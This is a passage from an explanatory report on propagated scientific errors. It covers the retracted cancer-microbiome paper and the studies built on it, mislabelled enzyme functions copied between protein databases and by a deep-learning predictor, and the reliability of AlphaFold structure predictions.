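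Austin and Korem (2025), two members of the team that wrote the defence, also challenged the reasoning behind the *Hepandensovirus* example. Their paper, *Compositional transformations can reasonably introduce phenotype-associated values into sparse features*, shows that a legitimate calculation can turn zeros into values linked to a disease. One common method replaces zeros with a small number, such as 1, then divides each count by the geometric mean of all the counts in the same sample and takes the logarithm. Before the logarithm, a zero becomes 0.1 in a sample with a mean of 10 and 0.01 in a sample with a mean of 100. If the mean differs between two cancers, the value for a microbe that neither contains will also differ, even though the calculation uses no information from other samples.

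Austin and Korem are right that such values do not prove leakage, which weakens the conclusion Gihawi and colleagues drew from the all-zero data. But this does not restore the original finding, because on their account the value for the shrimp virus would reflect the other counts in the sample, which were badly wrong. Dividing by each sample's own mean also does not readily explain why 71 different tumours had the same value.

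### Citations, downloads and corrections

*Nature* retracted the paper on 26 June 2024, more than four years after publishing it. The retraction notice, which Retraction Watch reproduced, says that expert reviewers had confirmed that some findings were affected and that the conclusions based on them were no longer supported. All the authors agreed to the retraction, four months after defending their conclusions in *Oncogene*. The paper had 610 citations when it was retracted.

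Many citing papers probably needed the finding only as background, but the problem is more serious for studies that downloaded the data. Gihawi and colleagues counted more than a dozen such studies and named 12. One compared the microbes in breast tumours from Asian, Black and white women. Another predicted breast cancer survival from a set of microbes that included *Methanothermus*, which lives in hot vents on the sea floor. The reanalysis found no *Methanothermus* reads in any of the breast cancer samples.

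Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Intratumoral microbiota is associated with prognosis in patients with adrenocortical carcinoma*, studied the same cancer as the *Hepandensovirus* example. They sorted tumours into two groups by their microbes and reported that the groups differed in survival. They also stained tumours from their own patients and found bacteria. Such staining can confirm that bacteria are present, but it does not confirm that the tumours fall into those two groups.

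Some researchers also got the data indirectly. cBioPortal, a public website for exploring cancer data, had added the microbial signatures for several cancers. Researchers studying mesothelioma, a cancer that usually affects the lining of the lungs, took the signatures from there and did not need to handle the original files. Reviews can spread claims further. *The potential role of genus Treponema in carcinogenesis* cites, among its evidence, a 2022 study that selected head and neck tumours from Poore and colleagues' dataset and reported that *Treponema* bacteria were enriched in cancers of the mouth.

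Journals and authors have handled the downstream papers in very different ways:

- In December 2024 the journal *iMeta* published an *Expression of Concern* (2024) about Li and colleagues' study. It advised readers to interpret the results with caution, and the authors agreed to analyse their data again.
- Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin (2025), in *Retraction Note*, withdrew a study that had predicted survival and response to drugs. Their input data came from the retracted paper, and they could not reproduce their results with an updated method. The retraction came almost 15 months after the original paper's.
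- Pentimalli, Krstic-Demonacos and colleagues (2025), in *Correction*, kept the conclusions of the mesothelioma study. They wrote that the exact microbes might be uncertain but that the overall findings "may still hold merit". The correction gives no new analysis to support this.
- Mowat, Dhatt and colleagues (2025), in *Correction*, deleted the citation from a paper on how fatty acids affect colorectal cancer cells, and changed nothing else.

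Deleting a citation is enough if a study cited the retracted paper only as background, but the mesothelioma study used the microbial data in its analysis. When Hermida and colleagues reran their own work, their result no longer held, so there is little reason to assume the mesothelioma result would hold if its analysis were rerun.

### What later studies still find in tumours

Researchers using better methods have since found far fewer microbes in tumours than Poore and colleagues did, but they have found some. Ge and colleagues searched all 5,734 whole genomes then available from TCGA. Of 64 cervical tumours, 50 had more than 1,000 reads from some type of HPV, as expected, since HPV causes the disease. Ge and colleagues found no evidence of a community of microbes in any of the 25 types of cancer they studied.

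In their 2025 study, Gihawi and colleagues trained new classifiers on samples from 8,908 patients with 22 types of cancer. The samples came from the UK's 100,000 Genomes Project, where differences between batches are smaller. The median AUC was a respectable 0.85, but when a classifier assigned a tumour to a given type, it was typically right only 18% of the time, because each type is a small share of the whole. Colorectal cancer was the exception, at 95%, followed by oral cancer at 45%. Colorectal tumours also had distinctive microbes in two other datasets, including TCGA.

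Dohlman, Mjelle and colleagues (2026), in *Biodiversity and biogeography of the multi-kingdom cancer microbiome*, analysed 16,369 tumour genomes from the same UK project. They first tested their method on simulated mixtures with known contents. In a sample of purely human DNA, filtering with the older human reference left 5 million human reads, and their full method left none. After they removed likely contaminants from the real data, only colorectal, oropharyngeal, oesophageal and gastric cancers consistently had microbial DNA above the background level. All four arise in the mouth, throat or gut, where microbes also live in healthy people.

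This result is more trustworthy than the one from 2020 because three different classification programs agreed on it and the microbes are biologically plausible. But Dohlman and colleagues treated a species as a contaminant if it was about equally common in every type of cancer, so they would also have discarded a real microbe that lived in all tumours. Both UK studies also used patients from the same project, so neither independently confirms the other.

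The studies still disagree about some cancers. Ge and colleagues found no microbial community even in colorectal cancer, whereas Dohlman and colleagues found more than one species in 94.7% of colorectal tumours. Outside the mouth and gut, the evidence is less consistent. ecancer's *New tool for examining cancer genomic data could improve treatment* describes an analysis that attributed many supposed tumour microbes to laboratory contamination but still detected microbes in some pancreatic tumours. These included *E. coli*, which can produce a toxin that damages DNA. *Systematic evaluation of TCGA tumor microbiota reveals context-dependent reliability* found many widely reported links between microbes and cancer to be statistically unreliable. It also supported a link for *Streptococcus anginosus*, which made oral cancer cells grow faster in the laboratory.

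Some claims based on the retracted data may therefore be true. Dohlman and colleagues found a species of *Treponema* enriched in oropharyngeal cancers, which fits the 2022 report about cancers of the mouth. That support comes entirely from the new data, and a study that used the old counts needs to be repeated before anyone can tell whether its result was right.

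## Predicted enzyme functions and errors copied between databases

The cancer microbiome error began with human DNA mislabeled as bacterial in a reference database. Protein databases have a similar weakness. Biologists use their records of what each protein does to interpret new genomes, plan experiments and train models, but few of the recorded functions come from an experiment on the protein itself.

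### How a protein gets its function label

Sequencing a genome reveals the amino acid sequences of its proteins but not what the proteins do. Finding that out in the laboratory is slow, so most proteins get their stated function, or annotation, from a program that looks for a similar sequence with a recorded function and copies that function.

UniProtKB, the most widely used database of protein functions, consists of Swiss-Prot, where expert curators review every entry, and TrEMBL, where programs annotate the entries. Swiss-Prot had 573,661 entries in June 2025, according to *The PROSITE database for protein families, domains, and sites*. Al-Fatlawi and Schroeder (2026), in *UniProt data pruning and the growing invisibility of the dark proteome*, counted about 200 million entries in all of UniProtKB in January 2026, so curators had reviewed roughly 0.3% of them. Even a reviewed entry may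 contain a prediction that a curator judged sound. De Crécy-Lagard, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of current machine learning models in predicting enzymatic functions*, cite estimates ranging from less than 0.5% to 15% for the share of UniProtKB proteins linked to experimental data.

Many of these proteins are enzymes, which speed up chemical reactions. Biologists classify the reactions with four-part Enzyme Commission (EC) numbers that run from general to specific. In EC 2.7.1.92, the 2 stands for enzymes that move a chemical group from one molecule to another. The 7 and the 1 narrow this to a type of phosphate transfer, and the 92 specifies the molecule that receives the phosphate.

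The last part is the hardest to predict, because similar enzymes often act on different molecules. Genes that arise by duplication, called paralogs, can keep similar sequences even when one gains a new function, because a difference of a few amino acids can be enough to change what an enzyme does. For example, *E. coli* has several sugar kinases that descend from a common ancestor and attach phosphate to different sugars. A program that copies the function of the nearest match may get the general reaction right and the sugar wrong. To tell paralogs apart, biologists also look at neighbouring genes, other enzymes in the same pathway and what happens to a cell that lacks the gene.

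### 453 predictions checked by hand

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Functional annotation of enzyme-encoding genes using deep learning with transformer layers*, introduced DeepECtransformer, a neural network that predicts EC numbers from amino acid sequences. They randomly split 22 million enzymes from UniProtKB into training, validation and test sets. In a comparison on 2 million test enzymes, about 97% of the EC numbers the tool assigned matched the database.

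That score is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. Swiss-Prot could have supplied at most about 1% of the 22 million enzymes, so the test mostly measured agreement with labels that other programs had assigned. Kim and colleagues removed redundant sequences, but a random split can still put close relatives in both the training and test sets, much as a medical imaging study might put images of the same patient in both.

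Kim and colleagues then applied the model to *E. coli* K-12, a well-studied strain in which about 1,600 genes still lack good experimental evidence of their function. The model predicted EC numbers for 464 proteins. They tested three of these proteins in the laboratory, and all three showed the predicted activity.

De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues checked 453 of the model's predictions one by one against databases and published experiments.

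| Verdict | Predictions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, but UniProt already gave the same function | 136 | 30% |
| Correct, but less precise than the UniProt entry | 27 | 6% |
| Correct, and missing from UniProt | 3 | 1% |
| Uncertain | 42 | 9% |
| Wrong: the function belongs to a paralog | 42 | 9% |
| Wrong: other published evidence contradicts it | 77 | 17% |
| Wrong: the same EC number repeated for many proteins | 126 | 28% |

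Of the 136 predictions in the first row, 121 matched an EC number in UniProt exactly. For 87% of those, the number was already in the UniProt version that supplied the training data, so the model may have reproduced an answer from its training data. Only 290 predictions would have been new to a UniProt user. Three of them were right, 245 were wrong and 42 remain undecided.

Some of the wrong predictions are biologically impossible. The model labelled the protein YjhQ as an enzyme that makes mycothiol, a substance that *E. coli* does not produce. It also predicted that another protein, YrhB, catalyses the same reaction as the enzyme QueD. Mutants without QueD cannot carry out that reaction, so YrhB evidently does not catalyse it.

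The repeated labels are harder to judge because a genome can contain many enzymes with the same EC number. For example, *E. coli* has 29 known histidine kinases, which help the cell respond to its surroundings. But none of the 12 proteins that the model added to this group resembles a histidine kinase, and experiments have already shown that eight of them do something else. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues write that "most" of the repetitions were errors, so a few of the 126 may be correct. Published evidence contradicts 119 predictions even when all 126 are excluded.

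The model probably defaulted to common labels when it found nothing informative in a sequence. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues estimated how much each amino acid had influenced each prediction. A few positions stood out in correct predictions, often ones known to matter for the enzyme's function, but hardly any did in wrong predictions. This is compatible with Kim and colleagues' earlier report that their network focuses on functionally important regions, because they had mostly examined enzymes with known functions.

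The 54% error rate should not be applied to predicted functions in general, because these proteins were still unknown only because easier methods had failed on them. The test set contained only enzymes that already had labels, so it did not show how poorly the predictions would do on these harder proteins, some of which may not be enzymes at all.

### How a specialist recognised the yciO error

Kim and colleagues tested three proteins, including YciO, whose gene de Crécy-Lagard had studied more than a decade earlier. According to Thomas (2025) in *Deep learning gets the glory, deep fact checking gets ignored*, de Crécy-Lagard knew at once that the prediction for YciO was wrong, and this prompted the review of all the other predictions.

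The model had predicted that YciO does the same job as its paralog TsaC. TsaC carries out the first step in a chemical modification of transfer RNA, the molecule that brings amino acids to a growing protein. Kim and colleagues mixed purified YciO with the ingredients of this reaction and measured a by-product. The activity was higher than the published range for the equivalent enzyme in another bacterium, *Bacillus subtilis*, so they counted the prediction as validated.

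But *E. coli* cannot survive without the *tsaC* gene, even when it makes extra YciO. If the two proteins did the same job, YciO could take over. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues also compared YciO with TsaC from *E. coli*, at the same enzyme concentration and in similar conditions. YciO made 0.14 nanomoles of product per litre per minute and TsaC made 2,800, which is 20,000 times as much. Enzymes often keep a trace of an ancestral activity that no longer matters in the cell, and this may be all the experiment detected. YciO's structure and neighbouring genes suggest that it works with a different kind of RNA, but its real function is still unknown.

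Of the other two predictions tested in the laboratory, the one for YgfF was right, but an existing classification of its protein family already pointed to the same function. YjdM showed the predicted activity in the test tube, but its gene usually lies far from other genes for that pathway, so de Crécy-Lagard and colleagues marked it as uncertain. The model's confidence scores did not help show which predictions were right. YciO scored 0.91, compared with 0.63 for YgfF and 0.61 for YjdM.

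Three tests could not have shown much about hundreds of predictions. Kim and colleagues chose the three at random from 179 suitable candidates, one from each of three enzyme classes. If 63% of the candidates had been wrong, there would still have been about a 5% chance of picking three correct ones.

Kim and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply or a correction. Their original paper is partly defensible, because it describes the predictions as candidates for further review and says that experiments must confirm them. It also reports a success, in which the model's prediction for an algal enzyme differed from UniProt's entry and a laboratory test showed that the prediction was right. The paper's claim to have validated "enzymatic activities" is literally true of YciO, but the mistake was to treat activity in a test tube as evidence of the protein's function in the cell. Two of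 the team later co-wrote a review, Kim, Ji and colleagues (2025), *Enzyme functional classification using artificial intelligence*, which credits deep learning with greatly speeding up the discovery of enzyme functions.

Thomas notes that the original paper had about 22,000 views, while the critique, then a preprint, had drawn only a fraction of that attention. Kim and colleagues ran their model on 128 million protein sequences from 70,600 genomes and offered the results, which nobody has checked by hand, as a resource for other researchers.

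### From a database to a paper and back

Wrong enzyme labels were already spreading through copying long before deep learning. *Ureidoglycolate hydrolase, amidohydrolase, lyase* (Percudani, Carnevali and Puggioni, 2013) traces one such error over 20 years. It began with a yeast enzyme that breaks down a compound called ureidoglycolate and releases urea. The researchers who published its gene sequence in 1991 called it ureidoglycolate hydrolase. A year later, the Enzyme Commission gave the same name to a plant enzyme that releases ammonia instead. The October 1993 release of Swiss-Prot then listed the yeast enzyme under the plant enzyme's EC number.

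Programs copied the wrong EC number to thousands of related genes. A Swiss-Prot curator also assigned it to the related enzyme in *E. coli*, probably because the yeast entry already had it. Researchers who worked out the three-dimensional structure of the *E. coli* enzyme took its reaction from the databases and printed it in their paper. Curators later cited that paper as evidence for the number, although the researchers had not tested the reaction. Another team tested it and found that the enzyme releases urea, but most databases kept the wrong label. Percudani and colleagues confirmed the result and pointed out that researchers studying a fungus that causes lung disease had used the wrong reaction to interpret their experiments.

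A wrong label can also make a sound method fail. *Probabilistic annotation of protein sequences based on functional classifications* describes a statistical method that assigned a correctly labelled enzyme to the wrong class, with a probability of 1, because one similar protein was mislabelled. Once the developers corrected that label, the method classified the enzyme correctly.

### A simple model of copied errors

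Gilks, Audit and colleagues (2005) call this process percolation in *Percolation of annotation errors through hierarchically structured protein sequence databases*. They extend their 2002 probabilistic model of it from one simple database to databases with several levels, to compare quality between the levels.

A much simplified version, which is not their own model, shows how a small error rate can grow. Suppose a database starts with *n*₀ entries, all correct. Each new entry copies the label of a randomly chosen earlier entry, and with probability *p* the copied label is wrong for the new protein. A wrong label never becomes right by copying. If a share *c* of the first *n* entries is correct, the next entry is correct with probability (1 − *p*)*c*, and the expected share becomes

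(*nc* + (1 − *p*)*c*) / (*n* + 1) = *c*(1 − *p*/(*n* + 1)).

Each new entry therefore lowers the share of correct labels by a small factor. Multiplying these factors as the database grows from *n*₀ to *N* entries gives a correct share of about (*n*₀/*N*)^*p*. If *p* is 5% and the database grows a thousandfold, the share is 1,000^(−0.05), or 71%. Although the program is right 95% of the time, 29% of the labels are wrong because the average entry is about seven copies away from an original.

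Experiments slow the decline. Suppose biologists verify a share *v* of new entries, which are then certain to be correct. A new entry is now correct with probability *v* + (1 − *v*)(1 − *p*)*c*. The correct share stops changing when this equals *c*, which gives

*c* = *v* / (*v* + *p* − *vp*).

The table keeps *p* at 5%.

| Share of new entries verified | Correct after thousandfold growth | Correct in the long run |
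|---|---|---|
| 0% | 71% | 0% |
| 0.3% | 71% | 6% |
| 5% | 76% | 51% |
| 31% | 91% | 90% |

In this model, verifying 0.3% of new entries, about the share of UniProtKB that curators have reviewed, makes almost no difference. To keep 90% of labels correct, biologists would have to verify nearly a third of new entries.

The model is too pessimistic in some ways. Real programs copy from similar proteins rather than random ones, many favour reviewed entries, and curators correct some mistakes. The choice of source matters most. If programs copied only from verified entries and still made 5% errors, about 95% of labels would be correct however large the database became. But a program can do this only if it can tell which entries are verified and one of them is similar enough to copy from.

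### Error rates in real databases

In *Annotation Error in Public Databases* (2009), Schnoes, Brown and colleagues measured how often databases mislabelled enzymes from 37 families whose functions were well established by experiment. The families belong to six superfamilies, each containing related enzymes that catalyse different reactions. They checked 7,255 labels in four databases: Swiss-Prot, TrEMBL, the archive GenBank NR, and the metabolic pathway database KEGG. They counted a label as wrong if the enzyme's sequence did not fit the known patterns of the family it was assigned to or lacked amino acids that the reaction needs.

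The table gives the average share of wrong labels for three of the superfamilies.

| Superfamily | GenBank NR | TrEMBL | KEGG | Swiss-Prot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enolase | 24% | 22% | 22% | about 0% |
| Crotonase | 12% | 32% | 46% | about 0% |
| Terpene cyclase | 5% | 8% | 3% | 4% |

The haloacid dehalogenase superfamily had the highest error rate, with an average of more than 60% of its labels wrong in the three databases that rely mainly on programs to assign them. Swiss-Prot had a much lower error rate overall, though a few families had high rates there too. About 85% of the errors in GenBank NR were overpredictions, in which the label gave a protein a more specific function than the evidence supported. Because most of the errors lean in this direction, a study that counts how many bacteria have a certain enzyme will tend to count too many.

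These figures are for difficult families and do not give an error rate for all proteins. The method seems sound. Other researchers later tested 27 of the proteins in the laboratory, and their results agreed with Schnoes and colleagues' verdict for 26.

The share of wrong labels also rose over time. In these families, almost none of the sequences submitted to GenBank NR in 1993 had a wrong label, compared with about 40% of those submitted in 2005. Copying probably contributed, because proteins similar to the early mislabelled ones were later added with the same wrong label. But the records do not show where each label came from, so Schnoes and colleagues could not determine how much of the rise copying caused.

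Studies using other methods have also found high error rates. Jones, Brown and Baumann (2007), in *Estimating the annotation error rate of curated GO database sequence annotations*, added errors to a database at known rates and used the effect to estimate how many errors it already contained. They estimated that 49% of annotations based on sequence similarity were wrong, compared with 13 to 18% of the others.

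In *Experimental and computational investigation of enzyme functional annotations uncovers misannotation*, Rembeza and Engqvist (2021) used laboratory tests to check database labels for EC 1.1.3.15, a class of enzymes that oxidise certain acids. They chose this class partly because it is easy to test. The enzyme database BRENDA listed 1,058 distinct sequences in the class, but only 17 had been characterised or manually curated. They tried to produce 122 of the proteins in bacteria and obtained 65 in a form they could test. From these tests and the structure of the sequences, they inferred that at least 78% of the class was mislabelled. Most of the mislabelled sequences lack a segment that every known enzyme of this class has, so a program could have caught those errors without an experiment.

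Machine learning can help find such mistakes. *Annotating the microbial dark matter with HiFi-NN* reports that a newer prediction tool did not assign EC 1.1.3.15 to 86% of the same sequences. This agrees well with the laboratory result, but rejecting a wrong label is easier than finding the right one.

### Why corrections do not reach the copies

Copies of an error can remain in databases after curators correct others. Promponas, Iliopoulos and Ouzounis (2015), in *Annotation inconsistencies beyond sequence similarity-based function prediction*, found 99 protein entries with the word "Putaitve" instead of "putative". Many of the proteins were similar to one another, so programs had probably copied the misspelling along with the function. Curators had corrected some of the entries, but Goudey, Geard and colleagues (2022), in *Propagation, detection and correction of errors using the sequence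 database network*, still found the misspelling in 83 GenBank records.

Correcting the copies of a wrong label requires finding them first, and that takes a record of where each piece of data came from, called its provenance. Goudey and colleagues examined 123 million bacterial records in GenBank and found structured information about the source of the annotation in 73% of them. In about a tenth of those, the source record had since been removed or merged with another. Programs often calculate a confidence score when they assign a label, but databases rarely store it.

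UniProtKB records provenance better. According to *Exploring protein glycosylation across GlyGen, UniProtKB, and related knowledgebases for data integration*, users can trace each statement in an entry to a publication, a rule for transferring annotations or an algorithm. A program could use this information to copy annotations only from tested proteins, but many proteins have no close relative that has been tested. Goudey and colleagues compared each of 10.6 million bacterial enzymes with the nearest experimentally confirmed protein that had the same EC number. In 19% of cases, the two sequences were less than 35% identical, which is weak support for a shared function.

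GenBank is an archive, and only the researchers who submitted a sequence can change its annotation. They have little reason to return to it years later. When Schnoes and colleagues rechecked a random sample of 111 wrong labels in GenBank NR, three had been corrected, one had been deleted, and 107 were unchanged.

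## Predicted protein structures used as if they were measured

Most of the protein functions listed in databases are predictions, and so are most of the structures. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what it can do. Measuring that shape in the laboratory can take months. Biologists can now look up a prediction instead, often one from the AI system AlphaFold. Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2 in 2021 and AlphaFold 3 in 2024.

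A predicted structure gives a position for every atom and looks much like a measured one, so readers can easily confuse the two. But unlike most function labels, AlphaFold's predictions come with confidence scores, which should make its errors easier to avoid.

### What AlphaFold takes in and gives out

AlphaFold 2 needs only a protein's amino acid sequence as input. Agarwal and McShan describe how it works in *The power and pitfalls of AlphaFold2 for structure prediction*. The program first searches databases for related sequences and aligns them. If two positions tend to change together across these sequences, they probably touch in the folded protein. A neural network combines this evidence with a table of which amino acids are likely to be close together, and a second network turns the result into coordinates. The program repeats the process several times to refine the structure.

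AlphaFold 2 learned from the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of experimental structures, and does not calculate the physical energy of a fold. Researchers disagree about how much physics it learned indirectly. AlphaFold 3 also accepts DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules, and predicts how they fit together with the protein.

The first confidence measure is pLDDT, short for "predicted local distance difference test". It scores each residue (each amino acid in the chain) from 0 to 100, estimating how well the distances between that residue and those around it would match an experimental structure. Scores above 90 count as very high confidence, 70 to 90 as confident, and below 50 as very low. Very low scores often mark stretches of protein that have no fixed shape.

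The second measure, predicted aligned error, estimates how accurately residues are placed relative to one another. For each pair of residues, it gives the expected error in the position of one when the predicted and true structures are aligned on the other. The error is measured in ångströms (Å), or ten-billionths of a metre. Two bonded carbon atoms are about 1.5 Å apart.

A predicted structure can score well on pLDDT and badly on predicted aligned error. In the prediction for OSBP1, which carries fats within the cell, several parts have high pLDDT, but the predicted aligned error indicates little confidence in how those parts are arranged. Someone who looked only at pLDDT could trust the whole shape when only the shapes of the individual parts are predicted with confidence. Agarwal and McShan advise against drawing biological conclusions from regions with a pLDDT below 70 or a predicted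 aligned error above 5 Å.

### What the scores leave out

Both scores describe a single predicted shape, but many proteins switch between shapes as they work. EMBL-EBI's *What AlphaFold 3 struggles with* gives the example of cereblon, a protein that is open on its own and closes when certain drug molecules bind to it. AlphaFold 3 predicts the closed shape in both cases.

AlphaFold may predict a protein's second shape mainly when that shape was in its training data. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* (2026) describes a version of AlphaFold 2 that researchers retrained without the alternative shapes in the Protein Data Bank. For proteins that switch between two folds, this version consistently failed to find an alternative fold that was missing from its training data.

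AlphaFold 2 also leaves out ligands, the molecules and ions that bind to a protein. Many enzymes need a metal ion or a helper molecule to work, and binding can change a protein's shape. Agarwal and McShan point out that neither score shows whether a predicted structure resembles the protein with or without its ligand.

A third gap is in predicting the effects of mutations, one of the uses biologists most want. AlphaFold 2's developers stated that they had neither trained nor validated it for this purpose.

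### The case for relying on predictions

Biologists have measured the structures of more than 200,000 proteins, according to *Reliability of AlphaFold2 Models in Virtual Drug Screening*. *AlphaFold two years on*, a review by Kovalevskiy, Mateos-Garcia and Tunyasuvunakool (2024) of Google DeepMind, reports that the AlphaFold Database reached about 214 million predictions in 2022. That is about a thousand predictions for each measured protein. Experimental structures cover about 10% of the human proteome, the full set of human proteins. Adding predictions with a pLDDT (AlphaFold's confidence score) above 70 raises this to 58%, according to *An outlook on structural biology after AlphaFold* (Rosignoli, Pacelli and colleagues, 2024). Without predictions, biologists would have no structure for most proteins.

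AlphaFold 2 earned its reputation in CASP14, a 2020 contest to predict protein structures, by reaching near-experimental accuracy on most targets. Experimenters had not yet made the structures public, which guarded against the answers leaking into the training data.

Agarwal and McShan also cite an assessment by a group of structural biologists, which found that the models were, on average, close to experimental quality across many kinds of protein and many uses, provided that users paid attention to the confidence scores. For example, the assessors looked for binding pockets, the hollows where ligands attach. Pockets in high-confidence parts of the models matched known binding sites as well as pockets in experimental structures did, but pockets in low-confidence parts generally missed them.

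Predictions have also made experiments faster. In X-ray crystallography, researchers record how a crystal scatters X-rays, but this doesn't capture all the information they need to work out the structure. They can often recover the missing information by starting from a similar structure. Kovalevskiy and colleagues describe a test on 215 recent structures that researchers had originally solved with a more demanding method, probably because they had no good starting structure. AlphaFold's predictions were close enough to use as starting structures for 208 of them.

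Some researchers have used a prediction as a hypothesis and tested it. One team used AlphaFold to predict how the protein midnolin binds the proteins it helps the cell destroy. The team then altered or removed the predicted contact region in several of those proteins, and midnolin no longer bound to them. If the prediction had been wrong, this experiment would probably have shown it.

### Comparing predictions with crystal data

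When a prediction differs from a published structure, either one could be wrong. Crystallographers produce the published structure by interpreting a density map, which shows where the electrons in a crystal are. Some researchers had argued that AlphaFold might be more accurate than the published structure where the map is unclear.

In *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) compared predictions directly with 102 high-quality density maps that they had calculated without using the published structures. The average correlation with the maps was 0.56 for the predictions and 0.86 for the published structures. The team had used AlphaFold predictions to help produce the maps, so any bias would probably have favoured AlphaFold.

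Terwilliger and colleagues also measured how far each residue's central carbon atom was from its published position. Experimental structures vary too, so the team compared these distances with those between pairs of structures of the same protein in different crystal forms.

| | Median difference | Residues off by more than 2 Å |
|---|---|---|
| pLDDT above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| pLDDT 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
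| pLDDT 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| pLDDT below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Same protein in two crystal forms | 0.3 Å | 5% |

Even the most confident predictions therefore differed from experimental structures about twice as much as experimental structures differ from each other. An error of 0.6 Å can matter a great deal when fitting a drug into a pocket, but it hardly matters when comparing distantly related proteins, whose structures may differ by 2 or 3 Å.

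Some of this error came from gradual bending across the whole protein or from whole parts being out of place. Adjusting the predictions to remove these distortions reduced the median difference per structure from 1.0 to 0.4 Å. The same adjustment reduced the difference between crystal forms from 0.6 to 0.4 Å. pLDDT is a local measure and is not meant to detect these distortions, so the 10% figure does not prove that the score is badly calibrated. It does show that a high pLDDT cannot guarantee a residue's position.

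The team then looked at side chains, the parts of amino acids that stick out from the backbone and often touch a ligand. They attached the predicted side chains to the experimental backbone so that errors in the backbone would not count. Among residues with a pLDDT of at least 70, 20% of side chains differed from the published structure, and at least 7% clearly contradicted the map. For pairs of crystal forms, the figures were 6% and 2%. The error rate was no lower among the residues that mattered most, those the original papers had mentioned by name, where 53 of 733 side chains (7%) contradicted the map.

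These proteins were easier for AlphaFold than most human proteins. About 86% of their residues had a pLDDT above 90, compared with 36% in the human proteome. A review by Kovalevskiy and colleagues repeats the main results without disputing them, and emphasises that the confidence scores predicted how well each region would agree with experiment.

### Docking and drug screening

Drug researchers use docking programs to fit candidate molecules into a protein's pocket and rank them, sometimes by the million. An error in the pocket's structure could lead researchers to pursue the wrong molecules.

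So far, laboratory results with AlphaFold 2 are better than its errors would suggest. *The transformative impact of AI-enabled AlphaFold 3*, a review, describes a search for compounds that activate a receptor called TAAR1. Of 30 compounds chosen with an AlphaFold structure, 18 activated it, compared with 7 of 32 chosen with an older kind of model. The review also reports that docking places known ligands less accurately in AlphaFold 2 structures than in experimental ones. A screen can still succeed because it only has to rank enough active compounds near the top of the list, and laboratory tests then rule out the inactive ones.

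AlphaFold 3 predicts the protein and the ligand together, so researchers can use it without a docking program. *AlphaFold3 versus experimental structures* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested it on G protein-coupled receptors (GPCRs), a large family of proteins that many drugs target. Mo gives the number of structures as 74. AlphaFold 3 predicted the overall shape of the receptors better than AlphaFold 2 did, but it often misplaced the ligand. The errors were worst when the ligand was an ion, a peptide (a short chain of amino acids) or a protein.

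A larger test on one viral protein was more favourable. Kim, Correy and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, used unpublished crystal structures of small molecules bound to Mac1, a coronavirus protein. AlphaFold 3 placed about 70% of the 489 molecules they could evaluate within 2 Å of the measured position, compared with 40% for a conventional docking program. It did about as well on molecules unlike any Mac1 ligand in its training data as on familiar ones. But up to 326 of the team's earlier Mac1 structures were public before the tested models' training cutoffs, so AlphaFold 3's training data probably included this pocket many times. It may do worse on a protein with few known structures. Morehead and Cheng (2024) tested a wider range of proteins and also found that AlphaFold 3 and similar models generally beat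 docking, but the models had difficulty when a ligand bound in a new way.

AlphaFold 3 was much worse at predicting how Mac1 itself changes shape. In 20 of the crystal structures, a loop of the protein had swung open by about 8 Å, and AlphaFold 3 predicted none of these openings. It predicted a twist in the backbone in four of the 19 structures that had one, and in eight that did not. *Assessing State-Specific Accuracy of Cofolding Models for Kinases and GPCRs* reports the same pattern in two major families of drug targets. The models often placed the ligand correctly but predicted the wrong state for the protein. This matters because a receptor's state can determine whether a drug switches it on or off.

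A model may also position a ligand correctly by relying more on memorized training structures than on chemistry. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers filled binding pockets with bulky mutations, leaving no room for the ligand. Models of this type still placed the ligand there with high confidence.

Researchers have measured errors in ligand position and protein state directly, but there is less evidence that these errors waste laboratory work. *CONFIDE* (2025), which introduces an alternative confidence score, describes the misdirection of experiments by confident but wrong structures only as a risk. The closest evidence is from Kim and colleagues, who used results from earlier screens of three other proteins, each with hundreds of tested molecules. AlphaFold 3's confidence scores separated real ligands from false leads less well than ordinary docking scores did. A laboratory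 that chose compounds by AlphaFold 3's confidence alone would probably have tested more failures than one that used docking scores.

### Interpreting mutations

A biologist may enter a mutated sequence into AlphaFold, see the usual structure, and conclude that the mutation does no harm. Two studies from 2026 tested whether mutations change AlphaFold 3's predictions as they change real proteins.

In *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026) replaced 5, 10, 20, 40 or 70% of the amino acids in each of 200 proteins. They chose replacements expected to do as much damage as possible, such as a large, water-loving amino acid in place of a small, water-avoiding one. They then compared the predicted structure for each altered sequence with AlphaFold 3's prediction for the original. A shorter account appeared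 at the machine-learning conference ICML as *Structural Memorization in AlphaFold*.

Single-chain proteins on average kept the same overall fold after 40% of their residues were replaced. Feldman and colleagues call the structures invariant, but only the fold was. They counted two structures as having the same fold if their similarity score was at least 0.5 out of 1, and one of their examples of a preserved fold scored 0.57. Finer details changed sooner. In proteins made of several chains, about half of the contacts between chains no longer matched the original prediction after 20% of the residues were replaced.

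Nobody measured the structures of the mutated proteins, so the study has nothing to check the predictions against. Natural proteins often share a fold even when most of their residues differ, and some of the mutated proteins might have kept their original fold. That is unlikely to explain the whole result, because evolution removes harmful changes, whereas Feldman and colleagues chose harmful ones. They also tested 15 proteins known to switch folds, using mutations at sites where earlier experiments had shown that they cause a switch, and AlphaFold 3 still mostly predicted the original fold.

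In *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure*, Liu, Calabrese and O'Hern (2026) used as ground truth 6,967 cases in which experimenters had measured a protein's structure both with and without a single mutation. Each unmutated protein had at least five experimental structures, so the team could separate the effect of a mutation from the ordinary variation between measurements.

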